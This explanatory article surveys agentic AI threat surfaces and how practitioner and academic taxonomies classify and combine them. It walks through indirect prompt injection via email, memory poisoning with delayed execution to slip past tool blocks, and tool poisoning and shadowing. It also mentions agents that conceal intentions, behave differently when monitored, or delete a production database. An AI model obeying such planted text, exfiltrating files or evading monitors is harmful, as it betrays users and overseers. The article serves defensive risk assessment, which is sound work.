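# Threat surfaces of agentic AI: how they are classified and how their combined risk is assessed

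## AI agents, threat surfaces and combined risk

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, a file store or an email account. A threat surface is any part of the system, or of its interactions with the world, where an attack can enter or a failure can arise. These surfaces include the text an agent reads, the memory it keeps, the tools it calls, the people who approve its actions and the other agents it works with. Researchers and security practitioners have classified them in several ways. Assessing their combined risk is a separate, harder task because an attack or failure at one surface can change what is possible at another.

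### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent runs that model in a loop. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, describe four parts of an agent. The first is its goal and state. The goal is the objective and the limits on how the agent may reach it, and the state is a running record of progress and intermediate results. The second part, reasoning and planning, uses the goal and state to choose the next step. The third, memory, keeps information for later steps, within one session or across many. The fourth is tools, which carry out the agent's decisions by acting on things outside it. The agent then observes what the tool returned, adds the result to its state and repeats the loop until the task ends.

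*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user asking an agent to update a file. A planner works out the steps, and an actor carries them out by calling a tool to read the file, generating the new content and calling another tool to write it. In simple agents, one language model both plans and acts.

The loop matters for security because it can carry a failure beyond the model's text. When a text-only chatbot produces something false or harmful, the failure usually ends with the text, unless a person or another program acts on it. Baek and colleagues point out that a manipulated input can alter an agent's reasoning, the resulting decision can change its memory or call a tool, the tool can change something in the world, and the agent can later read that changed world as new evidence. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks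 in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) similarly contrasts standalone language models, whose impact is only textual, with agents, which manipulate their environment directly.

Chatbots and agents differ by degree. Kim and colleagues rate systems on seven scales of flexibility, and a simple chatbot rates lowest on all of them. The scales cover how far the system relies on outside data, how much sensitive data it can reach, who determines its sequence of steps, what actions it can take, what it remembers, which tools it can use and how rich its user interface is.

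### An office assistant

An agent that works for one employee of a company might read her incoming email and the documents colleagues share with her, keep a memory between sessions, and be able to open her private files and send messages in her name. She might ask it to go through the morning's mail and send the project team whatever they need for Thursday. Without following a sequence of steps written in advance, the agent reads the mail, finds that a colleague wants the latest budget, looks up in its memory of an earlier session where the employee keeps it, opens the file and sends a reply.

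This office assistant is at the flexible end of five of the seven scales. Anyone who knows the employee's address can send it text, it can reach many kinds of sensitive data, the model determines the workflow, it can both retrieve information and act, and its memory persists. It is more restricted on the other two scales, because the employer fixes its tools beforehand and its interface is a plain chat window. The setup is ordinary, and the assistant has each of these abilities because its job requires them.

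### Threats, vulnerabilities and boundaries

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out much of the basic vocabulary in 2012, in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* for federal information systems. The guide defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, for instance by disclosing, altering or destroying information or by making a service unavailable. A vulnerability is a weakness that a source of threats could exploit, and it may lie in procedures and management as well as in software. An email containing malicious instructions is a threat to the office assistant, and the model's tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear in its input is a vulnerability. NIST also defines a predisposing condition, which is a circumstance that makes harm more or less likely once a threat event has begun. The assistant's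 standing access to every private file is a predisposing condition because, although it doesn't let an attacker in, it makes an intrusion worse.

Security engineers more often use the term "attack surface". The NIST glossary entry *attack surface* defines it as the set of points on the boundary of a system, or of one of its elements, where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. It therefore includes exits, such as the assistant's outgoing mail, as well as entrances. "Threat surface" is broader because it also includes the points where things go wrong without an attacker.

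A trust boundary is a point where information or authority passes between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the example of the line between the public internet and a private network, and advises that designers may need to treat data crossing such a line as untrusted and check or block it. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* says that some learners get stuck on the word "trust", and shortens the term to "boundary". It adds that engineers use the term for three things at once: a conceptual location, the policy that should apply there, and the technical system that enforces the policy.

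For the office assistant, there is a clear boundary between a stranger's email and the employee's own instructions. It is easy to state a policy that the assistant may read the email but must never follow orders in it, but enforcing that policy is harder. In ordinary software, as Kim and colleagues explain, programming languages, type systems and access controls regulate where data may flow. In a language model, text from any input can influence any output.

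Risk is typically a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely the event is. NIST's glossary entry *risk* also records a broader definition, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", but most methods for rating agents need the narrower one because it separates harm from likelihood.

### Attackers, errors and models with aims of their own

Suppose the employee's salary file ends up with an outsider. An attacker may have planted an instruction in an email, or the assistant may have confused two people with the same surname. The model may also have been pursuing an aim that its operators never gave it, which researchers call misalignment. For example, if its training rewarded it for closing requests, it may send the file to whoever asks, because that closes the request. The same leak can have different causes. NIST made the same point with the example of a server that goes offline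 through an attack, a malicious administrator, an administrative error, a hardware fault or a power failure.

Surveys of agent security differ in which of these origins they include and how they group them. Baek and colleagues include misalignment only if someone has induced or implanted it, or if it is exploitable as a security failure. Su and colleagues list agents that conceal their intentions in the same table as hijacking prompts and poisoned memory. Kim and colleagues have a separate category for hallucinations and model mistakes, alongside categories that describe a consequence, such as data leakage. The number of "threats" in one survey is therefore hard to compare with the number in another.

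The distinction also determines how to estimate likelihood. For attacks, NIST advises assessors to consider the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. For all other threats, it advises them to use historical evidence and other data. Attackers respond to safeguards by waiting, picking an easier target or changing their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. Accidental errors, such as confusing surnames, don't adapt in this way, so last year's error rate helps predict this year's if the system and its use stay the same. Misalignment is harder to judge from past behaviour. Baek and colleagues describe a concern that agents may behave differently when monitored or evaluated, and if they do, a clean test record is weak evidence about later behaviour.

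A single incident can result from both a model's error and an attack. Language models sometimes invent names of software packages that do not exist. Kim and colleagues report that attackers register malicious packages under the names that models invent most often, then wait for an agent to install one.

### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Three kinds of attack are common in the literature on agents. In direct prompt injection, the attacker's instructions reach the agent through the user's input channel and override or conflict with the instructions it should follow. The attacker need not be the user. For example, an employee who pastes in a "useful prompt" from a website may not notice that it includes a line added by an attacker.

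In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a document or an email, and never interacts with the agent directly. Kim and colleagues call this the most constrained position an attacker can have, but a highly realistic one. They cite EchoLeak, an attack on an enterprise assistant in which malicious content in an email caused sensitive data to flow to an attacker's server without any user action.

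Memory poisoning plants false information or instructions in what the agent stores and later retrieves. It is distinctive because its effect is delayed. For example, the office assistant reads an email giving a false new address for the accounts department and makes a note of it. Three weeks later, the employee asks it to send the invoices to accounts, and it uses the false address. By then the email may be gone, and the note looks like any other.

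Papers that use the term "memory poisoning" differ on how much access the attacker needs. Kim and colleagues attribute it to an internal adversary who can already reach the agent's components, an assumption they describe as strong and less practical. Baek and colleagues place it at the boundaries between the agent and its environment or tools, where poisoned content can come in with ordinary material. The second account better fits an assistant that takes notes on its mail, and under it the attack is much easier to mount.

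### The assistant's threat surfaces

Using these terms, we can list the office assistant's threat surfaces, with an example of an attack and of a failure without an attacker for each.

| Threat surface | Attack | Failure without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's instructions | Pasted text contains a hidden command | An ambiguous request leads to the wrong task |
| Incoming email | A stranger sends an indirect prompt injection | The model takes a quoted remark for an order |
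| Shared documents | Someone with editing rights plants instructions | The assistant uses an outdated draft |
| The model and its plans | A supplier's model contains a backdoor | The model invents a fact or pursues a wrong aim |
| Memory | An attacker plants a false note | An honest mistake returns in later tasks |
| Private files | An attacker exploits the assistant's access | The assistant opens more than the task requires |
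| Outgoing messages | Data leaves for an attacker's address | A message goes to the wrong person |
| Tools and their suppliers | A tool's description or update is malicious | A tool changes and returns wrong results |
| The employee's approval | A misleading summary wins her consent | Too many requests wear down her attention |
| Other agents | A compromised assistant sends a false request | A colleague's assistant passes on an error |

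The approval row applies only if the assistant must ask before it acts, and the row on other agents applies only if colleagues also have assistants. The rows also differ in kind, since email is a way in, memory is where a compromise can persist, and outgoing mail is a way out.

### The probability behind combined risk

Little mathematics is necessary to discuss these surfaces together. The conditional probability P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened, and it gives the probability of both:

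P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

NIST follows this pattern when it tells assessors to estimate, for a stated period, how likely a threat event is to begin and how likely it is to cause harm once begun, and then to combine the two. The same method works for longer sequences. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a malicious email reaches the office assistant in a given month with probability 0.5, that the assistant follows the instructions in such an email with probability 0.1, and that a private file then leaves the company with probability 0.4. The probability of a leak by this route is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2 per cent a month. Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

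Two events are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so that P(B | A) = P(B). For several independent events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

P(all of them) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The relevant probability is that of at least one failure when a single compromise is enough to do the harm, and of all the failures together when the harm needs every condition at once. If each of the ten surfaces in the table had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, independently of the rest, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one failed and about a one in ten trillion chance that all ten did.

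Unless the ten surfaces fail independently, even an assessor who has rated each one perfectly can only put limits on the combined risk. The probability of at least one failure could be anything from 5 per cent, if the surfaces always fail together, to 50 per cent, if no two ever fail in the same year. The probability that all ten fail could be anything from zero to 5 per cent.

Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its size, summed over all outcomes. A 2 per cent monthly chance of a leak that costs $50,000 comes to $1,000 a month. Expected harms from different surfaces can be added even when the events are dependent, provided that two events together cause as much harm as the sum of their separate harms. This is not always the case, and NIST warns that several risks that occur at the same time may together exceed what an organisation can bear, with an overall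 impact beyond anything in the separate assessments. Expected harm also does not distinguish frequent small losses from rare catastrophic ones, since a one-in-50,000 chance of losing $50 million also comes to $1,000.

### Two questions

Assessors must first choose the dimensions along which to divide an agentic system's threat surfaces. Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction that an assistant stores in its memory, and a week later the instruction causes the assistant to send out a private file. This attack could be classified under email, memory, unauthorised actions or lost confidentiality. Each classification would be correct, but Baek and colleagues argue that using only one of these dimensions can obscure the path of the compromise.

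Rating the surfaces one at a time takes less work than rating them together and is enough when the surfaces are independent and their harms simply add up, but it can mislead when they are not. NIST observes that attackers cannot reach some vulnerabilities until they have exploited others, and concludes that analysing a set of vulnerabilities together is more useful than analysing them individually. The office assistant's ability to send mail looks harmless in isolation, and so does its ability to read private files, but whether they are harmless depends on who else can influence how the assistant uses them.

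## Taxonomies drawn up by security practitioners

Four classifications of the threats to agents come from people who build, attack or defend such systems professionally. OWASP, an open community that publishes free security guidance, has a top-ten list. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published MAESTRO, a layered model. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, maintains a taxonomy of failure modes. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' methods. All four are based on what experienced people have seen, tried or expect to happen, rather than on a representative sample of incidents.

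Expert judgement of this kind is good evidence that an attack is possible and worth defending against, but much weaker evidence of how often the attack occurs. It also misses anything that all the experts have overlooked. Experts who spend their days attacking systems will probably list attacks more completely than the mistakes an assistant makes when no one is attacking it.

Some of the same people worked on several of the four taxonomies, which makes the agreement between them less impressive. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists Microsoft's Peter Bryan and Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, as members of OWASP's expert review board. Bryan also led Microsoft's taxonomy, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), and Zenity supplied techniques to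 ATLAS. Ken Huang, who wrote MAESTRO, contributed to the OWASP list. Microsoft and MITRE worked with 11 other organisations in 2020 on the matrix that became ATLAS. Memory poisoning appears in the OWASP list, Microsoft's taxonomy and ATLAS, but that overlap counts for less than three separate discoveries would.

### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

In a December 2025 press release, OWASP (2025) credits the list to over a year of work by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. Many of the endorsements in the release come from firms that sell protection for agents. These firms have a commercial interest in the risks sounding serious, though that doesn't make the entries wrong.

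Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a named incident or exploit to six of the ten entries and insist that the risks are not theoretical. The six examples are not equally strong evidence. EchoLeak, the email attack on an enterprise assistant, supports the first entry. The example for unexpected code execution is a demonstration by a security firm, Positive Security. The example for the last entry, an agent on the Replit coding platform that deleted a production database, involved no attacker. When OWASP announced the list, it gave no figures for how often each risk occurs or what it costs.

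The descriptions in the table follow *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders. The last column sorts the entries by whether they describe a way in, an attack mechanism, or a consequence. This classification is not OWASP's.

| Code | Entry | What happens | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Text in an email, file or web page replaces the agent's objective | Mechanism |
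| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool, within its permissions, to harmful effect | Mechanism |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or passes on more authority than it should have | Mechanism |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A third-party tool, model or prompt brings in hidden behaviour | Entry point |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code during a task | Mechanism or consequence |
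| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory steers later behaviour | Mechanism |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Entry point |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents and grows | Consequence |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves a harmful action because the agent is convincing | Mechanism |
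| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts against its purpose | Consequence |

Supply chain vulnerabilities and cascading failures show how different the entries are. A malicious tool is a place where trouble starts, and the entry leaves open what the trouble will be. Cascading failure is the reverse. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack, other defence agents accept the alert, and their automatic responses shut down systems that nobody was attacking. The first error might be a hallucination or an alert planted by an attacker, and the entry covers both. An assessor who ticks "cascading failures" has recorded how far the damage spread, with nothing about how it began. (The slide meant to explain how cascades arise repeats the explanation of memory poisoning almost word for word, probably through a copying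 error.)

The categories overlap because they differ in kind. To illustrate the exploitation of human trust, Sotiropoulos describes an assistant whose policy check has been corrupted by a poisoned memory entry. It tells a finance officer that a fraudulent supplier payment meets company policy, and the officer approves it. An assessor could file this case under memory poisoning or the exploitation of trust. His supply chain example involves a tool that connects an agent to the code-hosting site GitHub. An attacker causes the tool to return text suggesting further actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. This case would also fit goal hijack or tool misuse. Two equally careful assessors of the same system could therefore report different totals for each category.

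### MAESTRO

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) was developed by one author and published by an industry body. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) starts from six older methods for finding threats. The best known, Microsoft's STRIDE, sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Huang argues that these methods deal poorly with agents that act unpredictably, with attacks on machine learning and with interactions between agents. He bases this on a comparison of what the methods cover and does not report testing them on agents.

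The framework groups threats by the layer of the system in which they occur. The bottom layer is foundation models (layer 1), where the threats include model theft and hidden backdoors. Data operations (layer 2) covers databases and other stores from which an agent retrieves information. Agent frameworks (layer 3) are toolkits for building agents, and deployment and infrastructure (layer 4) is the cloud or company hardware that runs the agents. Evaluation and observability (layer 5) covers testing and monitoring, which an attacker might sabotage to hide other activity. Security and compliance (layer 6) spans all the other layers and includes AI agents that do security work themselves. The top layer is the agent ecosystem (layer 7), where agents interact with users, business applications and one another.

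The office assistant's model belongs in layer 1, and its notes and the employee's private files belong in layer 2. Misuse of its tools belongs in layer 7. The employee who approves its actions has no layer, because Huang treats people in the loop separately, in a list of design patterns.

Dividing threats by location is convenient for a company in which different teams run the model, the data and the servers, because each team can take its own layer. The drawback is that the same mechanism appears in several layers. Denial of service, for example, has an entry in four of the seven. Prompt injection has no entry under its own name in any layer, but it appears among the design patterns as a threat to conversational agents that accept a wide range of inputs.

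Some attacks cross the layers, and Huang lists five types:

- supply chain attacks, in which a compromised component in one layer affects others
- lateral movement, in which an attacker uses access to one layer to reach another
- privilege escalation, in which an agent or attacker gains unauthorised rights in one layer and uses them elsewhere
- data leakage, in which one layer exposes another's sensitive data
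- goal misalignment cascades, in which one agent's corrupted goal spreads to other agents

He also gives an example of an attack that moves through several layers. An attacker exploits a weakness in the infrastructure (layer 4) to reach a running agent, then uses that access to put malicious data in the agent's data store (layer 2). The next model update includes training on that data, which compromises the foundation model (layer 1).

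The method for applying MAESTRO has six steps. Users break the system into layers, identify the threats in each, look for threats that cross layers, assess likelihood and impact, plan their defences, and then implement and monitor them. The third step is valuable because it makes analysing the dependence between layers a separate task. But seven layers form 21 pairs, plus longer chains, and Huang gives no rule for choosing which to examine. In the next step, users assess the likelihood and impact of "each threat". A team could treat a whole chain as one threat, but it would need the probability of each step in the chain given the steps before it, and the framework has no procedure for estimating that.

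### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft's taxonomy covers the ways an agent can fail, whether or not someone is attacking it. The company's AI Red Team released the first version in April 2025. Microsoft says the taxonomy draws on failures the team found in the company's own agents, review by other groups in the company, and interviews with outside practitioners.

The first version divided failures into security and safety failures, and separately into novel and existing ones. Security failures compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity. Safety failures harm users or society, for example when a system gives some users worse service than others without instructions to do so. Novel failures were those nobody had observed in generative AI without agents. Existing failures were familiar from other AI systems but more likely or more damaging in agents.

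The novel failures in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* include an attacker taking over an agent, adding a malicious agent to a group, impersonating an agent, or manipulating the flow of work between agents. The existing failures that agents amplify include memory poisoning, indirect prompt injection (which Microsoft calls cross-domain prompt injection) and human-in-the-loop bypass, in which a harmful action gets past the person who should have stopped it.

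The distinction between new and existing failures helps a security team decide where it can adapt its current defences and where it must build new ones, but it is a poor guide to danger. Microsoft called memory poisoning "particularly insidious" in agents, although it belongs to the existing group. Novelty also depends on what people had observed by 2025, so a failure can be classed as new without being a large risk in any particular system.

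In June 2026 Microsoft added seven categories to its taxonomy and gave four reasons. First, open-source agent software had spread faster than security practice. OpenClaw, a framework released that January, received more than 336,000 stars on GitHub, and an early audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Second, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, had become dominant. The public register of software flaws gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025. Third, agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into products. Fourth, Microsoft's red team had spent 12 months attacking deployed agents.

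The new categories are:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** a plugin, tool or prompt template from a third party contains instructions in ordinary language that change the agent's behaviour without any malicious code.
- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent's final goal, without the attacker fully taking over the agent.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it does not have, and the agent coordinating the work fails to check.
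- **Computer-use visual attack:** text or images on a screen look harmless to people, or are invisible to them, but carry instructions for the agent.
- **Session context contamination:** material introduced early in a session biases the agent's later reasoning, and no single step triggers a safeguard.
- **MCP and plugin abuse:** an attacker exploits the trust built into these connections, for example with a malicious server that overrides the behaviour of a trusted one.
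- **Capability or architecture disclosure:** the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules that decide when it asks for human approval.

Microsoft says it gave goal hijacking its own category because the first version of its taxonomy did not sufficiently separate the mechanism of a compromise from the attacker's aim of redirecting the agent. The OWASP list also mixes different kinds of category in this way. Microsoft's revision only partly fixes the problem, since a poisoned tool description fits both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse.

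The seriousness of two of the additions depends on their context. Session context contamination occurs only across a sequence of steps, and an inspector who looked at each step separately would find nothing clearly wrong. For capability disclosure, an assessor cannot rate the severity of a leak without knowing what tools the agent has. Microsoft notes that leaked instructions are mostly an embarrassment for a simple chatbot, but for an agent they can show an attacker what to exploit.

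In 2025 Microsoft presented the first version of the taxonomy as grounded in concrete failures. The company now describes that version as "largely forward-looking" and says that a year of engagements confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others. The second version is therefore based on more observation, but Microsoft does not identify the failed predictions in its announcement. Knowing which ones failed would help readers judge how far to trust expert forecasts about agents, including this team's next ones.

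### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS groups attackers' methods, called techniques, under the aims they serve, called tactics. Tactics include reconnaissance, initial access, persistence (keeping a foothold) and exfiltration (getting data out). The design follows ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

The catalogue changes so quickly that descriptions of it soon go out of date. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in that autumn's version. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) had 16 tactics. The newest is lateral movement, in which an attacker spreads from one system to others. In describing it, MITRE says that agents may be valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

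In September 2025, MITRE and Zenity added 14 techniques and sub-techniques, the first large group specific to agents. These covered poisoning an agent's memory or conversation thread, changing its configuration, discovering its tools, and stealing data through those tools. Later additions include planting bait on web pages for agents that browse, using a victim's tools to destroy data, and using an agent already inside a network as a channel for an attacker's commands.

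Tool poisoning shows how fine the divisions have become. MITRE added it in March 2026 and split it into three types at the end of July. In the first, an attacker poisons a tool's definition, the text that describes the tool to the model. In the second, the attacker poisons its implementation, so that an email tool, for example, sends the right message but silently copies it to an outsider. In the third, the tool returns manipulative content while it runs. If an uncompromised tool fetches poisoned data from somewhere else, MITRE classifies that under a separate technique.

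These distinctions affect which defences work. The email tool with the hidden copy does not depend on the model following malicious instructions, so training the model to ignore them would not help. A poisoned definition works through the model, and the dangerous tool may never run. MITRE describes "tool shadowing", in which one tool's definition changes how an agent uses another, trusted tool because the model reads both definitions together. Inspecting the trusted tool alone would not reveal the attack.

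ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE defines "Feasible" as having worked in research, "Demonstrated" as having worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" as having been used by an attacker in a real incident. In the July 2026 release, memory poisoning and indirect prompt injection are both "Demonstrated", while direct prompt injection and exfiltration through an agent's tools are "Realized". The grades don't measure how often a technique is used. They also cover only known uses, so a "Demonstrated" technique may have succeeded in attacks that nobody detected or reported.

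### One attack under four taxonomies

The attack on the office assistant has five steps. The assistant stores an emailed instruction as a note, and a week later it sends out a private file. The table shows the closest category for each step, assuming that the same stranger sends the email and receives the file.

| Step | OWASP | MAESTRO | Microsoft | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the email and obeys it | Agent Goal Hijack | Agent goal manipulation (layer 7) | Cross-domain prompt injection | Prompt infiltration via a public-facing application, then indirect prompt injection |
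| It saves the instruction | Memory and Context Poisoning | Data tampering (layer 2) | Memory poisoning | Context poisoning: memory |
| A week later, it follows the note | Agent Goal Hijack | Agent goal manipulation (layer 7) | Goal hijacking | Delayed execution of instructions |
| It opens the private file | Tool Misuse | Agent tool misuse (layer 7) | Goal hijacking | Agent tool invocation |
| It sends the file out | Tool Misuse | Data exfiltration (layer 2) | An effect, not a failure mode | Exfiltration via agent tool invocation |

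An assessor using the OWASP list would record the attack as three entries, or four if they decide that the assistant's access to every private file is also an abuse of privilege. The entries are accurate, and each comes with advice on prevention. But they don't record the order of the steps or the week's delay, so nothing distinguishes the attack from three unrelated weaknesses in the same assistant.

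MAESTRO shows which layers the attack passes through. It enters at the ecosystem layer, moves down into the data layer, stays there for a time and then moves back up, so a company can see which teams need to cooperate. The classification does not show why the attack worked, which is that the model treated text from an outsider as an instruction. The label "data tampering" would apply equally to an intruder editing the database directly.

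Microsoft's taxonomy separates cause from effect by listing failure modes and their effects separately. A defender also learns from it that prompt injection and memory poisoning are existing problems that agentic systems make worse. The categories do not show the order of steps in an attack, but Microsoft recognised the need for it. The 2025 whitepaper included a case study in which an attacker corrupts an agent's memory and uses it to steal data, which is very nearly the attack on the office assistant.

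ATLAS retains more of the sequence than the other three and is the only one with a category for the delay. MITRE explains that an attacker might want a delay because some agents block certain tools during any exchange that contains untrusted material. If the instruction takes effect only in a later exchange, the email is no longer present and the block doesn't apply. The safeguard at one surface (incoming email) fails because of another surface (memory), even though it works as designed. Someone who rated the two surfaces separately could therefore give the email safeguard the highest rating.

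ATLAS cannot easily describe the same sequence without an attacker, because it catalogues adversaries' methods. Suppose a colleague writes in good faith, "please always send the budget to our consultants". The assistant makes a note of it, the company later changes consultants, and the assistant sends this year's budget to the old firm. The path and the harm are the same as in the attack. Microsoft's taxonomy can accommodate such accidents, and OWASP's covers at least some of them under cascading failures and rogue agents.

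The evidence grades don't apply to the whole sequence either, because each grade covers a single step. MITRE grades only the last ATLAS technique in the table as "Realized" and the rest as "Demonstrated". Every step has worked somewhere, but they might not all work in a row against one assistant, since a filter that misses the email might still catch the outgoing file.

### For and against flat lists

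The main argument for flat lists is that people need common names before they can cooperate. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a note by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, part of a governance framework for AI in finance, reuses OWASP's codes, so a bank and its supplier can both refer to "ASI06" and mean the same thing.

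Lists are also easy to use. A small company can check its assistant against ten entries in an afternoon and will probably find something to fix. It could not in that time map every path an attacker might take, and an unfinished threat model would not protect it. OWASP (2025) claims only that the list is a "clear starting point".

The objection is that a list encourages its users to treat related entries as separate, which can distort an estimate of combined risk in either direction. In the invented example of the office assistant, the monthly chance of a leak is 2 per cent. Suppose an assessor rates goal hijack, memory poisoning and tool misuse at 2 per cent each, and all three ratings reflect that same leak. Adding them gives 6 per cent, three times the true figure. If the assessor instead notices that the leak needs all three, and multiplies the ratings as if they were independent, the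 result is one in 125,000, which is far too low. The assessor could not detect either error from the list alone.

A longer list of threats does not solve the problem of assessing combined risk. Ten entries make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. Most of these combinations are unimportant, and the names alone don't show which ones matter, because that depends on the system. Memory poisoning combined with tool misuse is a serious risk in an assistant that can email strangers, but a much smaller one in an assistant that can only write drafts.

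Defenders of lists can fairly answer that this is a complaint about how people use them. Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and tells builders to ask, for each failure mode, whether it can occur in their system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. The conditions matter most because one failure mode is often a condition for another. A team that writes down these links starts to turn its list into a set of attack paths, and it still needs the list's terms to name the steps.

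The difference affects which defence a company chooses. A company working from the OWASP entries might ask one team to filter incoming mail, another to check what enters memory and a third to restrict the assistant's tools, and each team might reasonably decide that its own remaining risk is small. If the company worked from the path instead, it would see that the private file has to leave by email whatever happened earlier. Requiring the employee's approval before the assistant sends a file to a new address could stop the stranger's attack, if she sees the real recipient and attachment and not the assistant's summary of them.

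## Taxonomies built from research reviews, and what they leave uncovered

Academic researchers have built taxonomies by reviewing published studies, and several classify a threat along more than one dimension. A false note in the office assistant's memory, for example, gets separate labels for the component it corrupts, how it got there and the harm it does. Reviewers who start from a defined set of studies can also count the threats that researchers have tested and those they have only named.

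These taxonomies depend partly on the practitioners' lists. Kim and colleagues, whose search ran from 2023 to October 2025 and produced 128 papers, used OWASP's names for risks, such as "prompt injection" and "memory poisoning", among their search terms, which made threats that OWASP had already named easier to find. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 and separately consulted the OWASP and MITRE material for terms and attack patterns that the academic literature might not yet contain.

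### Four labels for each threat

Baek and colleagues describe a threat with four kinds of label, which they write as

T = (S, B, P, A).

S is the affected surface, which can be one of the four parts of an agent (goal and state, reasoning and planning, memory and knowledge, action and tools), the agent's policies and logic, its infrastructure, its supply chain, or the arrangements for governing and overseeing it. B is the boundary the attack crosses to enter or spread. The main boundaries are between the agent and a person, another agent, a tool or service, or the wider environment. Three more cover infrastructure, supply chain and governance.

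P is the security property that the attack violates. The properties are confidentiality, availability, human oversight, physical safety for agents that control machines, and the integrity of the agent's goal, of its stored knowledge, of its actions and authority, and of its dealings with others. A is the architecture in which researchers have tested the threat: a single agent, a hierarchy under a coordinating agent, a pipeline, a group of peers or a changing network. A sixth label covers multi-agent systems whose structure the reviewers could not classify.

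Each position can hold several labels. The table shows how the reviewers coded two attacks that other researchers carried out. The first comes from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, banking and travel tasks, and the second from MAMA, a study of leaks between agents.

| | AgentDojo | MAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A tool returns data containing instructions, and the agent turns to the attacker's task | One agent extracts invented personal details that only another agent held |
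| Affected surface (S) | Reasoning and planning; action and tools | Memory and knowledge |
| Boundary (B) | Agent and tool | Agent and agent |
| Violated property (P) | Goal integrity; action and authorisation integrity | Confidentiality |
| Tested architecture (A) | Single agent that calls tools | Four to six agents, each connected to all the others |

One dimension is not enough to classify threats. Sorting them by boundary alone would group AiTM with MAMA, although the two need different defenses. In AiTM, an attacker intercepts the messages between agents and changes what the agents do. Signing the messages could stop the interception, but it would not stop a properly identified agent from requesting too much from other agents, as in MAMA.

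Unlike the other three labels, the architecture label records which architectures researchers have studied. Tool poisoning, for instance, has only the single-agent label, although an attacker could also poison a tool that a team of agents uses. Baek and colleagues warn against reading a missing label as a sign of safety.

They also warn that the labels record neither the order of events nor their causes. For example, the labels for the attack on the office assistant would include reasoning, memory and tools as surfaces, and goal integrity, knowledge integrity, authorisation and confidentiality as properties. A different email could tell the assistant to send the private file immediately and then save a note saying that the employee approved the transfer, and this attack would get the same labels. A check on what enters memory could stop the first attack, but in the second the file would be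 sent before the check ran.

The same limit affects threats that are combinations by definition. One of the taxonomy's 32 threat families, cross-tool exploitation, covers attacks that use several legitimate tools to do what no single tool would permit. Its labels match those of ordinary attacks on one tool: the surface is action and tools, the boundary is between agent and tool, the property is authorisation, and the tests used single agents. An assessor can see that tools are working together from the family's name, but not from its labels.

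An assessor should be equally careful not to assume that every combination of labels in a row has been tested. The family for leaks of contextual data lists three boundaries and all six architecture labels, which would make 18 pairs. Baek and colleagues say that the labels in a row need not occur together in any one attack or experiment. The row summarises findings from different studies in different settings, so some of the 18 pairs may be untested.

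### Design choices and cascading risks

Kim and colleagues link the seven scales of flexibility, on which the office assistant rated high, to seven risks. They number the risks R1 to R7 and sort them into three groups.

| Group | Risks | Design choices that raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | R1: many kinds of untrusted interface | Open input, persistent memory, more tools |
| Model | R2: following the wrong instructions; R3: unconstrained flow of data; R4: hallucinations and mistakes | A workflow that the model determines |
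| Consequence | R5: leaks of private data; R6: unauthorised actions and corrupted data; R7: drained resources | Access to sensitive data, power to act, a richer user interface |

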